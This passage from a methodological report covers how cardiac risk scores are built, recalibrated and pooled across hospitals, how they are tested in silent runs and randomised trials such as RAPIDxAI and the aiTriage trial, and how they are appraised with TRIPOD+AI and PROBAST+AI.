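In the local data alone, the sign appears to more than triple the odds of an arrest. The combined estimate is an increase of about 70%, which is probably closer to the truth.

This method gives the earlier estimate too much weight if the earlier patients differed from the current ones. If the sign's effect varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.4, the variance of the earlier estimate should be 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. Its weight then falls from 25 to 5, and the combined β rises to 0.76. Developers should choose these weights before the analysis, since trying several and keeping the best result is another way to overfit.

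### Updating an established score

Updating an existing score needs even fewer parameters. After the intercept, the next thing to correct is the slope. If that isn't enough, developers can re-estimate particular β's or add a new predictor Z:

logit(πᵢ) = a + b × LPᵢ + γZᵢ

LPᵢ is again the log-odds from the original score, and b corrects the slope.

The Singapore team could have done this with MEWS, the early warning score they used for comparison. A model with the MEWS total and two measures of heart rate variability has three parameters and would need about 560 patients under the earlier assumptions. It would also have answered the team's question more directly, by showing whether heart rate variability adds anything to the usual vital signs. However, it would keep any mistake in how MEWS weights blood pressure against breathing rate.

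Correcting the intercept and slope can greatly improve a model's predicted risks in a different population. Ebrahim trained models on British patients from a large stroke trial and tested them on patients from other countries. Within six months, 80% of the British patients had died or become dependent on others, compared with 55% of the patients from other countries. The predicted risks were wrong by 20 to 22 percentage points on average. Recalibration on 500 local patients reduced this error to between 1.4 and 2.3 points for Firth regression and the pretrained models.

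Recalibration can also do harm. In a simulation where the new patients came from the same population and 10% had the event, recalibrating one model on 100 patients raised its average error from 1.5 to 3.5 points. The model needed little correction, and a correction based on about ten events was very noisy. Even recalibrating on 500 patients made calibration slightly worse if the original model had been built on 3,000 patients from the same population.

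Hospitals seem to update their models rarely. Saelmans and colleagues found that only 7 of the 56 models in use had been updated. Developers had recalibrated one of the seven, a random forest that predicts whether an abnormal heart rhythm will return after treatment. None of the seven is listed as having gained a new predictor.

### Pooling hospitals and leaving each one out

Hospitals with small datasets can pool them to give the model more events. Developers can then use internal-external cross-validation to estimate how well the model transfers between hospitals. They build it on data from all the hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital.

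Suppose four hospitals have 4,125 patients and 188 arrests between them. The results might look like this:

| Hospital left out | Arrests used to build the model | Arrests at the hospital left out | Arrests predicted there | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (925 patients) | 145 | 43 | 41 | 1.05 |
| B (1,100 patients) | 138 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| C (700 patients) | 153 | 35 | 25 | 1.40 |
| D (1,400 patients) | 128 | 60 | 66 | 0.91 |

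As in any cross-validation, every round has to repeat the whole process. The developers then build the final model on all four hospitals. By the shrinkage formula, 4,125 patients are enough for about 22 parameters, compared with five for hospital A alone.

The O:E ratio averages about 1.01, which looks excellent, but a fifth hospital would want to know how far its own ratio could be from 1. A standard random-effects calculation separates real differences between hospitals from chance. On the log scale, it gives an average μ of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.106, and a standard deviation between hospitals, τ, of 0.157. The 95% prediction interval for a new hospital is

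μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²) = 0.01 ± 4.30 × √(0.157² + 0.106²)

This corresponds to an O:E ratio of 0.45 to 2.3. The interval is wide mainly because four hospitals are too few to estimate well how much hospitals vary, which is why t is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. With eight hospitals and the same variation, the interval would be about 0.66 to 1.5.

The developers should also find out why hospital C had more arrests than predicted. It may treat sicker patients or define an arrest differently, although with only 35 arrests, some of the gap could be due to chance. If all four hospitals use the same ECG recorder, the procedure won't test how well the model works with a different one.

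### Federated training

Hospitals that cannot share patient records can still train a model together. In federated training, a central computer sends the current β's to every hospital. Each hospital calculates how they should change to fit its own patients, and returns only the totals. For logistic regression, these totals are

Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

where yᵢ is the patient's outcome, pᵢ the predicted risk and xᵢ the measurements. The central computer adds up the totals, adjusts the β's and repeats the process until they stop changing. Because the sum over all patients is the same as the sum of the hospitals' totals, the result is the same model that pooling the records would give.

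Neural networks are harder to train across hospitals. Each hospital usually trains its own copy for a while before a central computer averages them, and the copies can drift apart if the hospitals' patients differ.

Federated training makes more events available, but it doesn't remove the differences between hospitals. The hospitals still have to agree on definitions and units, and errors are harder to find when nobody can see all the records. Federated training also doesn't guarantee privacy. If a hospital has only one patient with a cardiac arrest, the totals it shares could reveal that patient's measurements.

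### Models pretrained on other tables

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN bring in more general outside information. Their training on simulated tables works much like a Bayesian prior that favours patterns common in tables but contains nothing specific to hearts. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists medical uses from dementia to coronary heart disease, often with very little data.

Results for TabPFN are mixed so far. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, cite 21 earlier comparisons on clinical data. TabPFN did best in seven, other machine-learning methods did best in seven, and the remaining seven had no overall winner. In their own test, on 12 public tasks with 788 to 139,528 patients, TabPFN beat the best of 12 other methods in two tasks and lost in ten. Most AUROC differences were within 0.02. Even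 the smallest of these datasets is larger than many single-hospital ones, so the study provides little evidence about smaller datasets, where pretraining should help most.

Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (June 2026), simulated small datasets by cutting 13 large health datasets down to 50 or 350 records. TabPFN's AUROC was higher than that of LightGBM, a popular tree method, by 0.032 with 50 records and 0.015 with 350. Its average calibration error was also lower, by 6.1 and 1.0 percentage points. The study did not include logistic regression, which would have been a stronger comparator than LightGBM at these sizes.

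Ebrahim compared TabPFN with penalised logistic regression, and some of the results favour TabPFN. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, the median calibration slope was between 1.02 and 1.19 for TabPFN and about 0.74 for the regression. Across 1,000 randomly chosen simulation settings, the three pretrained models were estimated to have clearly lower calibration error than regression in 25% to 38% of settings, mostly those with small datasets and many predictors, and clearly higher error in none.

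Good results at one hospital may not carry over to another. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* reports an AUROC of 0.964 in patients held out from the original data, 0.925 in later patients and 0.858 at another hospital. The model's margin over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) was 23% smaller at the other hospital than in the held-out patients. The test groups were small, though, as the published percentages are consistent with groups of 105, 59 and 78 patients.

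Results were worse in the cardiac example. *Validation of accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Tran, 2025) used data on 992 patients with heart failure, 94 of whom died suddenly. TabPFN did significantly better than the other models in cross-validation, but every model was close to chance on the independent test, and their ranking reversed. If the test used a fifth of the patients, it had about 19 sudden deaths and a margin of error of about 0.14 for the AUROC, so sampling error may explain part of the drop and the reversal.

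Another concern is that a pretrained model may have been trained on the public data used to test it. This can't happen if all the training tables were simulated, but *Real-TabPFN* (2025) describes a version of TabPFN with further training on real tables. Its developers used only tables with more than 10,000 rows, which excluded all their own test tables, and checked the descriptions for shared sources. Other researchers' test data could still overlap with the training tables. Shaktah and colleagues used public data and describe TabPFN's training as primarily synthetic, which doesn't rule out overlap. Ebrahim excluded one model because its training on public tables created this risk. A hospital's unpublished records are safer for testing.

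Hospitals should also check the software's settings. TabICLv2, another pretrained model, has a default setting that makes predictions more extreme. In simulations with 3,000 patients and a true average risk of 3%, its average predicted risk was about 2.4%.

Sharing a pretrained model for testing is also awkward, because TabPFN uses the original patients' records whenever it makes a prediction. To test it, a second hospital would need either a copy of those records or access to a computer that holds them.

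### Synthetic patients

Another option is to add artificial patients to a small dataset. A generator learns the patterns in the real records and produces new records that resemble them. As with SMOTE, all of the generator's information about arrests comes from the same few real patients.

Suppose 4 of the 43 Singapore patients who had an arrest showed a certain ECG sign, which is 9.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 22%. A good generator could use these 43 patients to produce 4,300 artificial arrest patients, 9.3% of whom would have the sign. Software that treated the artificial patients as real would calculate an interval from 8.4% to 10.2%. The true share could still be 4% or 22%, because the data still come from only 43 real arrest patients.

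Huet-Dastarac and colleagues found that generated records improved LightGBM, raising its AUROC by 0.076 with 50 real records and by 0.008 with 350. The best ones came from large language models, which may have contributed knowledge from their training. But for TabPFN, repeating real records at random worked about as well as generating new ones.

They attribute the gains to a larger sample, but repeated records contain no new patients. It seems more likely that the extra rows change how the software behaves, for example by letting a tree method make more splits. They also chose how many records to add by testing on 10,000 real records, which a small hospital wouldn't have. They suggest such a hospital use cross-validation instead.

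Synthetic records are more useful for planning a study, testing software or sharing an imitation of private data. Researchers should never count them as real events or use them for the final test of a model.

### Machine learning against regression

Whether a hospital should use machine learning depends on how much better it performs than logistic regression. Ebrahim cites a systematic review that found no benefit from earlier machine-learning methods in clinical prediction. Several newer studies have found a benefit.

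Three of these papers compare TabPFN, tree methods and logistic regression on the same patients. *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning* covers bleeding in the brain after stroke treatment, *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* covers recovery from stroke, and *Interpretable machine learning for prediction of leptomeningeal metastasis in lung adenocarcinoma* covers the spread of lung cancer to the membranes around the brain.

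| AUROC in test patients | TabPFN | Best tree method | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding after stroke treatment | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.949 |
| Recovery from stroke | 0.816 | 0.789 | 0.700 |
| Spread of lung cancer | 0.842 | 0.798 | 0.833 |

Machine learning had a large advantage only in predicting recovery from stroke, but all the models scored about the same there on a measure that focuses on how many flagged patients have the outcome. For the other two outcomes, logistic regression beat every tree method and scored within 0.01 of TabPFN.

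The ranking of methods can also depend on the performance measure. In the bleeding study, XGBoost had the lowest AUROC of the three methods but the best Brier score (0.047, against 0.051 for TabPFN and 0.053 for regression). The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome.

Other studies that included a second hospital had similarly mixed results. In *Prognostic prediction of pulmonary neuroendocrine carcinoma using a transformer-based artificial intelligence model*, TabPFN was best at predicting which patients would be free of cancer after one and three years, but logistic regression was best at five years. Calibration was noticeably worse at the second hospital. *Predicting persistent fever in patients with cancer receiving antibiotics* reports AUROCs at the original hospital of 0.82 for TabPFN and 0.76 to 0.80 for regression and tree methods, with overlapping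 intervals.

*Development and validation of an explainable artificial intelligence model* reports the clearest cardiac result in favour of machine learning. Its models predict cardiac arrest, death and dangerous rhythms after a heart attack. Random forests and XGBoost ranked patients better than logistic regression, both in the original data and at a second hospital. However, the original data came from MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database, so the result doesn't show that these methods would do better with 43 events.

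Logistic regression was not the best method in any of Shaktah and colleagues' 12 tasks, but it was one method compared with eight based on trees, and most of the tasks had thousands of patients. For a small dataset, a penalised regression with a few predictors is a sensible baseline. If a more flexible model is only slightly better, the regression is usually the better choice, because another hospital can test and update its equation without the original records.

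### Building, updating or only testing

A hospital should start by looking for an established score that predicts the same outcome. What it does next depends mainly on how many events it has:

| Situation | Best use of the data |
|---|---|
| A suitable score exists, and there are fewer than about 50 local events | Test the score and look for large errors |
| A suitable score exists, and 50 or more local events show that its risks are wrong | Correct the intercept, and the slope if necessary |
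| A suitable score exists, and the hospital has a promising new measurement | Add the measurement to the score, if the sample is large enough for the extra parameters |
| No suitable score exists, but the sample is large enough for a short list of predictors | Build a model and test it at other hospitals |
| No suitable score exists, and the sample is too small | Pool data with other hospitals or keep collecting |

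Fifty events is only a rough guide. It matches Ebrahim's advice to recalibrate on at least 500 patients when one in ten has the event. With that many events, the margin of error for the O:E ratio is still almost 30%.

By this rule, the Singapore team would have tested MEWS on its patients and then extended it, instead of building a new score.

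## Silent running, clinical trials and effects on patients

A score can predict risk accurately at several hospitals and still make no difference to patients. It helps patients only if clinicians learn something new from it and act on what they learn, and the action works.

A score that flags most cardiac arrests may prevent only a few of them. In the earlier toy example of 1,000 emergency patients, score A flagged 32 of the 40 who later had a cardiac arrest. Suppose doctors would have monitored 20 of those 32 anyway. If staff act on half of the other 12 flags, and monitoring prevents a third of the arrests in those patients, the score prevents two arrests per 1,000 patients.

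Doctors often already know which patients are at risk. In the 2016 chest-pain study by Heldeweg and colleagues, doctors working without the new score admitted 237 (93%) of the 254 patients who had an event. At its cut-off of 9, the score identified only 71%. The comparison favours the doctors, because they had blood tests and more time, and many of the events were procedures that patients had because they were in hospital. But it suggests that there are few missed patients for such a score to find. The score has more potential to prevent unnecessary admissions, since doctors also admitted 58% of the patients who had no event.

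Clinicians may also ignore a score, and studies of old records cannot show whether they will. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes an AI that read the ECGs of 1,032 American patients whose doctors had already called in the emergency team to open a blocked artery. The AI would have cut false alarms from 41.8% to 7.9%. The review notes that this reduction is modelled, because no doctor had to decide whether to trust the AI and stand the team down.

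Sometimes a risk score cannot shorten hospital stays because the delays have other causes. The PRESC1SE-MI trial compared repeating the troponin test for a heart attack after one hour with repeating it after three. It covered 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals in 11 countries, according to Clinical Lab Products (2026). Faster testing was safe, but the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that it did not shorten stays or lead to more patients going home directly. EMJ's *Rapid Heart Attack Testing and ED Stay* (2026) reports the researchers' view that waits for specialists, admission procedures and free beds may matter more. Faster results do help in some hospitals. Radcliffe Cardiology's *hs-cTn Risk Stratification Safely Cuts ED Stays for ACS* describes a troponin strategy that shortened stays and let more patients leave safely.

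### Silent running

The safest way to start finding out is silent running, in which a hospital operates the score on live patients but hides the output from the clinicians who treat them. Researchers also call this a silent trial or shadow mode. For a cardiac score, it would work like this:

1. Connect the frozen score to the hospital's live data, and run it at the moment when staff would use it, with only the information available by then.
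2. Store each score with its inputs and the time, where the treating clinicians can't see it.
3. Log every patient the score was meant for, including those it couldn't score, and record why.
4. Wait until the outcomes are known, which takes 30 days for a 30-day MACE score, and link them to the stored scores.
5. Compare the results with limits the hospital set beforehand, such as the longest acceptable delay and the most alerts per shift.

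Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, tested a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model ran on the hospital's computers for the first six months of 2024. It made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions, and the team checked its accuracy month by month.

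A silent run can expose failures that a test on old records misses. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in a silent run on current patients. The team found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After corrections, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

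Missing inputs are another common problem. The 2012 study excluded patients with an irregular rhythm or a noisy ECG. In live use, these patients would have no score, and a busy nurse might mistake the blank for a low risk. A silent run measures how often scores are missing and how long they take to appear. The delay matters for a score that needs five minutes of clean ECG before the calculation can start.

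A score's AUROC can easily lead readers to underestimate how many alerts it will produce. At its cut-off of 60, the 2012 score flagged 30% of patients. An emergency department with 50 such patients a day would get 15 alerts, about two of them for patients who go on to have a cardiac arrest.

Silent running can also reveal local miscalibration, and it avoids the problem that a score in use prevents some of the events it predicts. But checking calibration requires enough events. At the rate of the 2012 study, a six-month run would include about 11 arrests, and the O:E ratio would have a margin of error of roughly 60% either way. Most silent runs of cardiac arrest scores will therefore be much better at finding broken data feeds than at checking calibration.

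A silent run can't show whether staff would believe the score, how they would act on it, or whether patients would benefit. It also can't show the harm of trusting a wrong score, because staff don't see the scores. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials mainly as a cheap check before an expensive randomised trial. Silent trials have no agreed standard yet. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, cites a survey by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance and wide variation in how teams run and report them. A hospital told that a product has "passed a silent trial" should ask what the team measured and for how long.

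### Small supervised use

The next step is to show the score to a few clinicians and watch what they do. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for such studies. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups agreed on it, and it covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Researchers must describe who will use the system, for which patients, at what point in their care, and what effect they expect it to have.

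For a chest-pain score, a small study might involve five emergency doctors on weekday shifts, with a senior colleague checking every decision to send a patient home. Each doctor would write down a plan before and after seeing the score. If the plans almost never change, a large trial would probably be a waste of money. If they change often, the doctors' reasons show whether they understand the score or, for example, mistake 60 out of 100 for a 60% risk.

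A small study gives little information about rare harms. If doctors send 100 patients home based on the score and none has an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Researchers would need about 300 such patients with no events to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, the limit most emergency physicians will accept.

Two related guidelines apply to the trials that follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that SPIRIT-AI covers a trial's plan and CONSORT-AI covers its published report, including how people worked with the AI and what errors it made.

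### Why trials often randomise hospitals

Showing that a score changes outcomes requires a comparison with similar patients who did not have the score, and randomisation is the best way to make the groups similar. Trials usually randomise individual patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI for heart and circulatory disease, and 22 of the 27 with simple parallel groups randomised individuals. (The first author is Angus Ong, not Marcus Ong, who led the Singapore research.)

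Randomising individual patients works well for an app on a patient's phone but less well for a score that emergency doctors use. The same doctor would see the score for one patient and not for the next, and might start applying what they learned from it to everyone. The two groups would also share the same monitored beds, so giving a bed to one patient because of the score could leave a patient in the other group without one. Randomising whole hospitals or teams avoids most of these problems. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes an American trial of an AI that checks ECGs for signs of a weak heart, which involved 120 care teams and 22,641 patients.

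The price is a loss of precision, because patients at one hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The number of patients has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of outcome variation that lies between hospitals. With 250 patients at each of 12 hospitals and a ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is about 3.5, so 3,000 patients provide as much information as about 860 individually randomised patients. Adding hospitals helps more than adding patients at the same hospitals.

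In a stepped-wedge trial, such as PRESC1SE-MI, every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the new method at a randomly chosen time. This design suits hospitals that all want the new method, but researchers have to separate its effect from other changes over the same period.

A cheaper design alternates days with and without the AI. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports a 2024 study in Busan, South Korea, in which doctors saw the AI's reading of the ECG only on some days. The AI caught more major heart attacks than doctors did alone (96.7% against 68.3%) but more often wrongly flagged patients who weren't having one. However, staff know which days the AI is in use, so they could behave differently on those days or delay a borderline decision.

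A trial of any design needs a very large number of patients if its outcome is deaths or arrests. A trial that randomised individuals would need about 147,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40 arrests per 1,000 patients to 38, as in the toy example. Most trials therefore measure outcomes that change more, such as admissions or time to treatment.

### From the Singapore studies to aiTriage

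The Singapore research has reached the randomised-trial stage, but with a different product from the 2012 score. After 2012, the group at Singapore General Hospital concentrated on chest pain and produced the scores of Liu and colleagues (2014) and Heldeweg and colleagues (2016). Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020) then applied new measures of heart rate variability to chest-pain patients in *Heart rate n-variability (HRnV) and its application to risk stratification*.

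These papers provide less independent support than their number suggests. Heldeweg and colleagues recruited patients from March 2010 to August 2015. A later paper, *Utilizing machine learning dimensionality reduction for risk stratification of chest pain patients*, used patients from the same department between September 2010 and July 2015, so the two studies probably share many patients. Heldeweg and colleagues also screened 39 candidate predictors and tested their score on the same patients they used to build it, so its AUROC of 0.780 measures only apparent performance.

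Meanwhile, the group was turning its research into a device called aiTriage. According to the National Health Innovation Centre's *aiTriage™ Intelligent system for real time risk stratification*, a one-year grant of 250,000 Singapore dollars paid for 12 prototypes, and a start-up, TIIM Healthcare, was founded in November 2017. The start-up licensed the device in 2019, according to Duke-NUS (2023), the medical school that helped develop it. Singapore's regulator, the Health Sciences Authority, approved aiTriage as a Class C medical device in November 2022.

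aiTriage combines heart rate variability from five minutes of ECG with age, medical history and other risk factors to give a score from 1 to 100. It may not be the 2012 model, which predicted cardiac arrest within 72 hours in severely ill patients, whereas aiTriage predicts MACE in patients with chest pain. It doesn't seem to be the published 2016 score either, because it uses blood pressure and oxygen levels, which the 2016 score does not. Duke-NUS says the developers will refine the algorithm as they collect more cases, so the version in use may change.

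Approval of aiTriage came before any trial result. Duke-NUS reports that a randomised trial began at Singapore General Hospital in February 2023 and had recruited more than 70 patients by April. Marcus Ong said its purpose was to "prove the value of aiTriage" and find its best uses. A public registry entry, first posted in July 2025, almost certainly describes the same trial. Syfrah (2025), which copies the entry, gives start and completion dates of November 2022 and December 2025. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *RCT aiTriage Chest Pain Risk Stratification* lists 1,120 patients at two hospitals, Singapore General and National University Hospital.

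This trial was registered more than two years after the first patient enrolled, which is a weakness. Researchers normally register a trial before it starts so that readers can check whether they changed the main outcome after seeing some of the data.

The main outcome is the admission rate, which the team expects to fall by 10% to 20%. If doctors normally admit 70% of these patients, as in the 2016 study, and the two groups are equal in size, the trial would have about a 70% chance of detecting a 10% fall (to 63%) and would almost certainly detect a 20% fall (to 56%).

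The trial is much too small to show that the extra discharges are safe. Perhaps 200 patients in each group would go home, and at an event rate of 1% within 30 days, two of them would have an event. Ruling out a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 1,550 discharged patients in each group.

Even a clear fall in admissions would be hard to attribute to the score, because doctors in the aiTriage group also follow a new protocol. Duke-NUS says that the standard observation period for low-risk patients can be cut from eight hours to two. A shorter protocol with an older score, or with no score, might reduce admissions as much.

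As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published results from the trial and no separate test of aiTriage outside Singapore General Hospital. The patients from National University Hospital could provide the first such test if the team reports their results separately. The trial excludes patients without a normal heart rhythm, so it will not fill that gap left by the 2012 study.

### RAPIDxAI

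RAPIDxAI, a larger trial of a similar kind of tool, had a disappointing main result. It took place in six city and six rural emergency departments in South Australia. Six hospitals used the AI and six gave usual care. The team registered the trial in December 2020, more than two years before the first patient enrolled (ANZCTR, *Re-engineering the clinical approach to suspected cardiac chest pain assessment*, 2020).

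The tool interprets troponin results. Modern troponin tests can detect very small injuries to the heart, but the cause may be kidney disease or an infection. The tool estimated how likely each patient was to have a type 1 heart attack, which happens when a fatty plaque in a coronary artery ruptures, and recommended what to do. The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem, and counted deaths from cardiovascular causes, heart attacks and unplanned cardiovascular readmissions within six months. The figures in the table come from the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024).

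| | AI hospitals | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome at six months | 26.0% of 1,568 | 26.4% of 1,461 |
| Invasive angiography, if the AI did not classify the patient as type 1 | 5.2% of 1,265 | 9.4% of 1,186 |
| Statins, if the AI classified the patient as type 1 | 82% of 303 | 68% of 275 |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days of going home from the emergency department | 0.86% of 4,664 | 1.1% of 4,350 |
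| Main outcome among everyone who had a troponin test | 9.4% | 10.4% |

The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* reports a hazard ratio of 0.99 for the main outcome, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.14, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The interval may be too narrow. Its width is almost exactly what 793 events would give in a trial that randomised individuals, so either outcomes hardly varied between hospitals or the calculation did not account for the grouping of patients by hospital.

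Doctors did send fewer patients for invasive angiography (an X-ray of the coronary arteries through a tube in a blood vessel) when the AI rated a type 1 heart attack as unlikely. Patients benefit from avoiding an unnecessary procedure without harm, although the main outcome doesn't count this. The press release's figures for other drugs are less reliable. For example, it gives the rate of antiplatelet treatment as 56% but prints the same count as for statins, 248 of 303, which is 82%.

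The changes were too small to affect the main outcome. The difference in statin use was about 42 extra patients. Suppose 30% of them would otherwise have had an event and, generously, that statins prevented a quarter of those events within six months. There would then have been three fewer events out of about 400. Kristina Lambrakis, who led the study, thinks doctors will probably need to use the AI's advice more for outcomes to improve.

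Healio (2024) describes the exploratory result in the last row of the table as a sign of possible benefit among all the patients in the emergency department. Before accounting for the grouping of patients by hospital, the difference is borderline statistically significant, and with only 12 hospitals, even a little variation between them would make it non-significant. The difference also comes almost entirely from the about 11,000 patients outside the main group, who had normal troponin or no suspected heart problem. Roughly 4.8% of these patients had an event in the AI hospitals, compared with 6.1% in the others. A tool for interpreting raised troponin had the least to offer them, so a difference between the hospitals' populations seems at least as likely an explanation. Medicom (2024) reasonably calls such findings hypothesis-generating.

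### The Taipei ECG trial

AI has done better where its result calls for a single urgent treatment. In Taipei, researchers tested an AI that reads ECGs for ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack in which a coronary artery is usually completely blocked. Doctors need to open the artery as soon as possible and already have a team on call to do it. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, the trial included 43,234 patients, and the median time from arrival to treatment in the emergency department was 82 minutes with the AI and 96 without it (P = 0.002).

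The difference from RAPIDxAI makes sense because doctors agree on the one action to take after a STEMI alert, and it works better the sooner they take it, whereas a probability of type 1 heart attack leaves them with several choices. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a September 2026 review, suggests that emergency departments have adopted AI most readily where earlier recognition leads directly to treatment.

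The evidence is much weaker than the total of 43,234 patients suggests, though. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* notes that the comparison of treatment times included only 77 patients with the AI and 68 without, and that it was not an intention-to-treat analysis, which would have kept all patients in their randomised groups. If the AI affected which patients had the procedure, the two small groups may have differed in other ways. The saving of 14 minutes is plausible and useful, but it does not prove that more patients survived.

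### The 2026 review of 31 trials

Ong and colleagues found the same pattern across cardiovascular AI. Of the 31 trials they reviewed, 22 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, but that outcome usually measured a step in care, such as scan time or the number of new diagnoses. Only three trials used death, a new vascular event or the return of disease as the main outcome. One of these, a trial of AI-generated ECG alerts to doctors in Taiwan, included 15,965 patients and found that the death rate within 90 days was 17% lower with the alerts (confidence interval 1% to 30%).

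The main result of the meta-analysis is a 26% lower risk of MACE with AI tools that interpret medical images (risk ratio 0.74, interval 0.58 to 0.96). It combines three trials and loses statistical significance if any one of them is left out. It also has little bearing on cardiac risk scores, because about 93% of the 23,218 patients were in a trial of decision support for people who had already had a stroke, and the other two trials used CT scans to measure blood flow in the coronary arteries. RAPIDxAI, which the review does not include, recorded 793 events alone, compared with 873 in these three trials combined.

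The review's total of 1,685,717 trial patients can also mislead, because 92% of them came from one British study of AI stethoscopes. The stethoscopes did not significantly change the number of new heart failure diagnoses. Across four trials of AI-enhanced ECGs for finding heart failure, including the British study, the pooled risk ratio was 1.22, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.14. The review's summary table instead gives 1.36, which is the result without the British study.

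Ong and colleagues judged only seven of the 31 trials to have a low risk of bias. Fifteen raised some concerns and nine had a high risk, most often because patients and staff knew who had the AI or because of how researchers measured the outcome. The reviewers rated the certainty of every pooled result as low or very low. The typical trial reported only 57% of the AI items in CONSORT-AI. Many trials did not state which version of the algorithm they tested, so a hospital could not be sure that the product on sale was the version tested.

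## What appraisal standards and the law require

Singapore's regulator approved aiTriage before its trial had any results, which broke no rule. Permission to sell a score is separate from sound evidence that it works and from a complete report of how its developers built it. A well-tested score can still be illegal to sell, and complete reporting doesn't make a weak study sound.

### Complete reporting

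Researchers use the TRIPOD+AI checklist to check that a paper on a prediction model reports everything important. The checklist, set out in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), has 27 items divided into 52 subitems. It covers both regression and machine learning, and replaces a 2015 version.

Several items apply directly to small single-hospital studies. Authors should describe where the data came from, how representative they are, and how many centres took part. They should explain how they arrived at the sample size and why it was large enough, separately for developing and testing the model. They should also describe the internal validation, list any differences between the development and test data, and report performance with confidence intervals. They should publish the full model so that others can calculate its predictions.

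In their 2012 Singapore paper, Ong and colleagues meet some of these standards by naming the hospital, the dates, the exclusions and the number of events. They don't justify the sample size or publish a formula or code for the score. They give a confidence interval for how much its AUROC exceeds that of MEWS, but not for the AUROC itself (0.781). The checklist appeared 12 years later, so they could not have followed it, but without the formula no other hospital can test the score.

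TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist, and its developers point out that it does not test quality. A paper on 43 arrests at one hospital could satisfy every item if it reported its limits openly. The same caution applies to *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), a tool that scores how fully papers follow the checklist.

### Sound evidence

Readers can judge the evidence using PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool designed for models of any type. Assessors answer 16 questions about how the developers built the model and 18 about how they tested it. "Yes" is always the favourable answer, so a "no" flags a possible problem, and the assessors decide whether it is serious enough to affect their rating.

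Moons and colleagues say that building a model is like manufacturing a drug, which happens once, while testing the model is like evaluating the drug, which can happen many times. Assessors therefore rate the quality of the development separately from the risk of bias in the reported accuracy. A sound test can reliably measure how poorly a badly built model works. They also rate applicability, meaning how well the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use.

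The table applies the questions to the 2012 study, which is almost 13 years older than the tool. Nan Liu, who worked on the study, later helped write the tool. The first 11 questions are the same for development and testing, and their answers are the same here because the team used the same patients for both. Another assessor might reasonably answer some questions differently.

| Question, shortened | Answer | Reason |
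|---|---|---|
| **Patients and data** | | |
| Appropriate data source? | Yes | The team collected the data for this purpose |
| Appropriate study design? | Yes | It followed patients forward from arrival |
| Representative patients? | No | Office hours only, and no irregular rhythms |
| **Predictors** | | |
| Measured the same way in everyone? | Probably no | ECG recordings lasted from 5 to 30 minutes |
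| Processed the same way? | Probably yes | The same software handled every recording |
| Measured without knowing the outcome? | Probably yes | Staff took the readings at triage |
| Available when staff would use the score? | Probably yes | Five minutes of ECG is enough |
| **Outcome** | | |
| Appropriate definition? | Probably yes | Sudden death or resuscitation is fairly clear |
| Assessed the same way in everyone? | Probably no | For patients sent home, the team checked only public hospital records |
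| Assessed without knowing the predictors? | No information | The paper does not mention blinding |
| Appropriate time interval? | Yes | 72 hours suits a triage decision |
| **Analysis: building the model** | | |
| Reasonable sample size? | No | 43 arrests for 25 measurements |
| Predictors handled appropriately? | Probably yes | The method did not cut continuous measurements into bands |
| Missing data handled appropriately? | No | The team dropped 100 recordings that were noisy, abnormal or incomplete |
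| Recalibrated after balancing the groups? | No | The output is a score from 0 to 100, not a risk |
| Overfitting addressed? | Probably no | The paper describes no shrinkage or tuning |
| **Analysis: testing the model** | | |
| More than apparent performance? | Yes | Leave-one-out testing |
| Reasonable sample size? | No | 43 arrests, against a usual minimum of 100 |
| Missing data handled appropriately? | No | As above |
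| Tested at the real event rate? | Yes | The test used all 925 patients |
| Leakage avoided when splitting the data? | Not applicable | There was no single split |
| Every step repeated in resampling? | No | The team chose the cut-offs using all the outcomes |
| Appropriate performance measures? | No | No calibration or net benefit |

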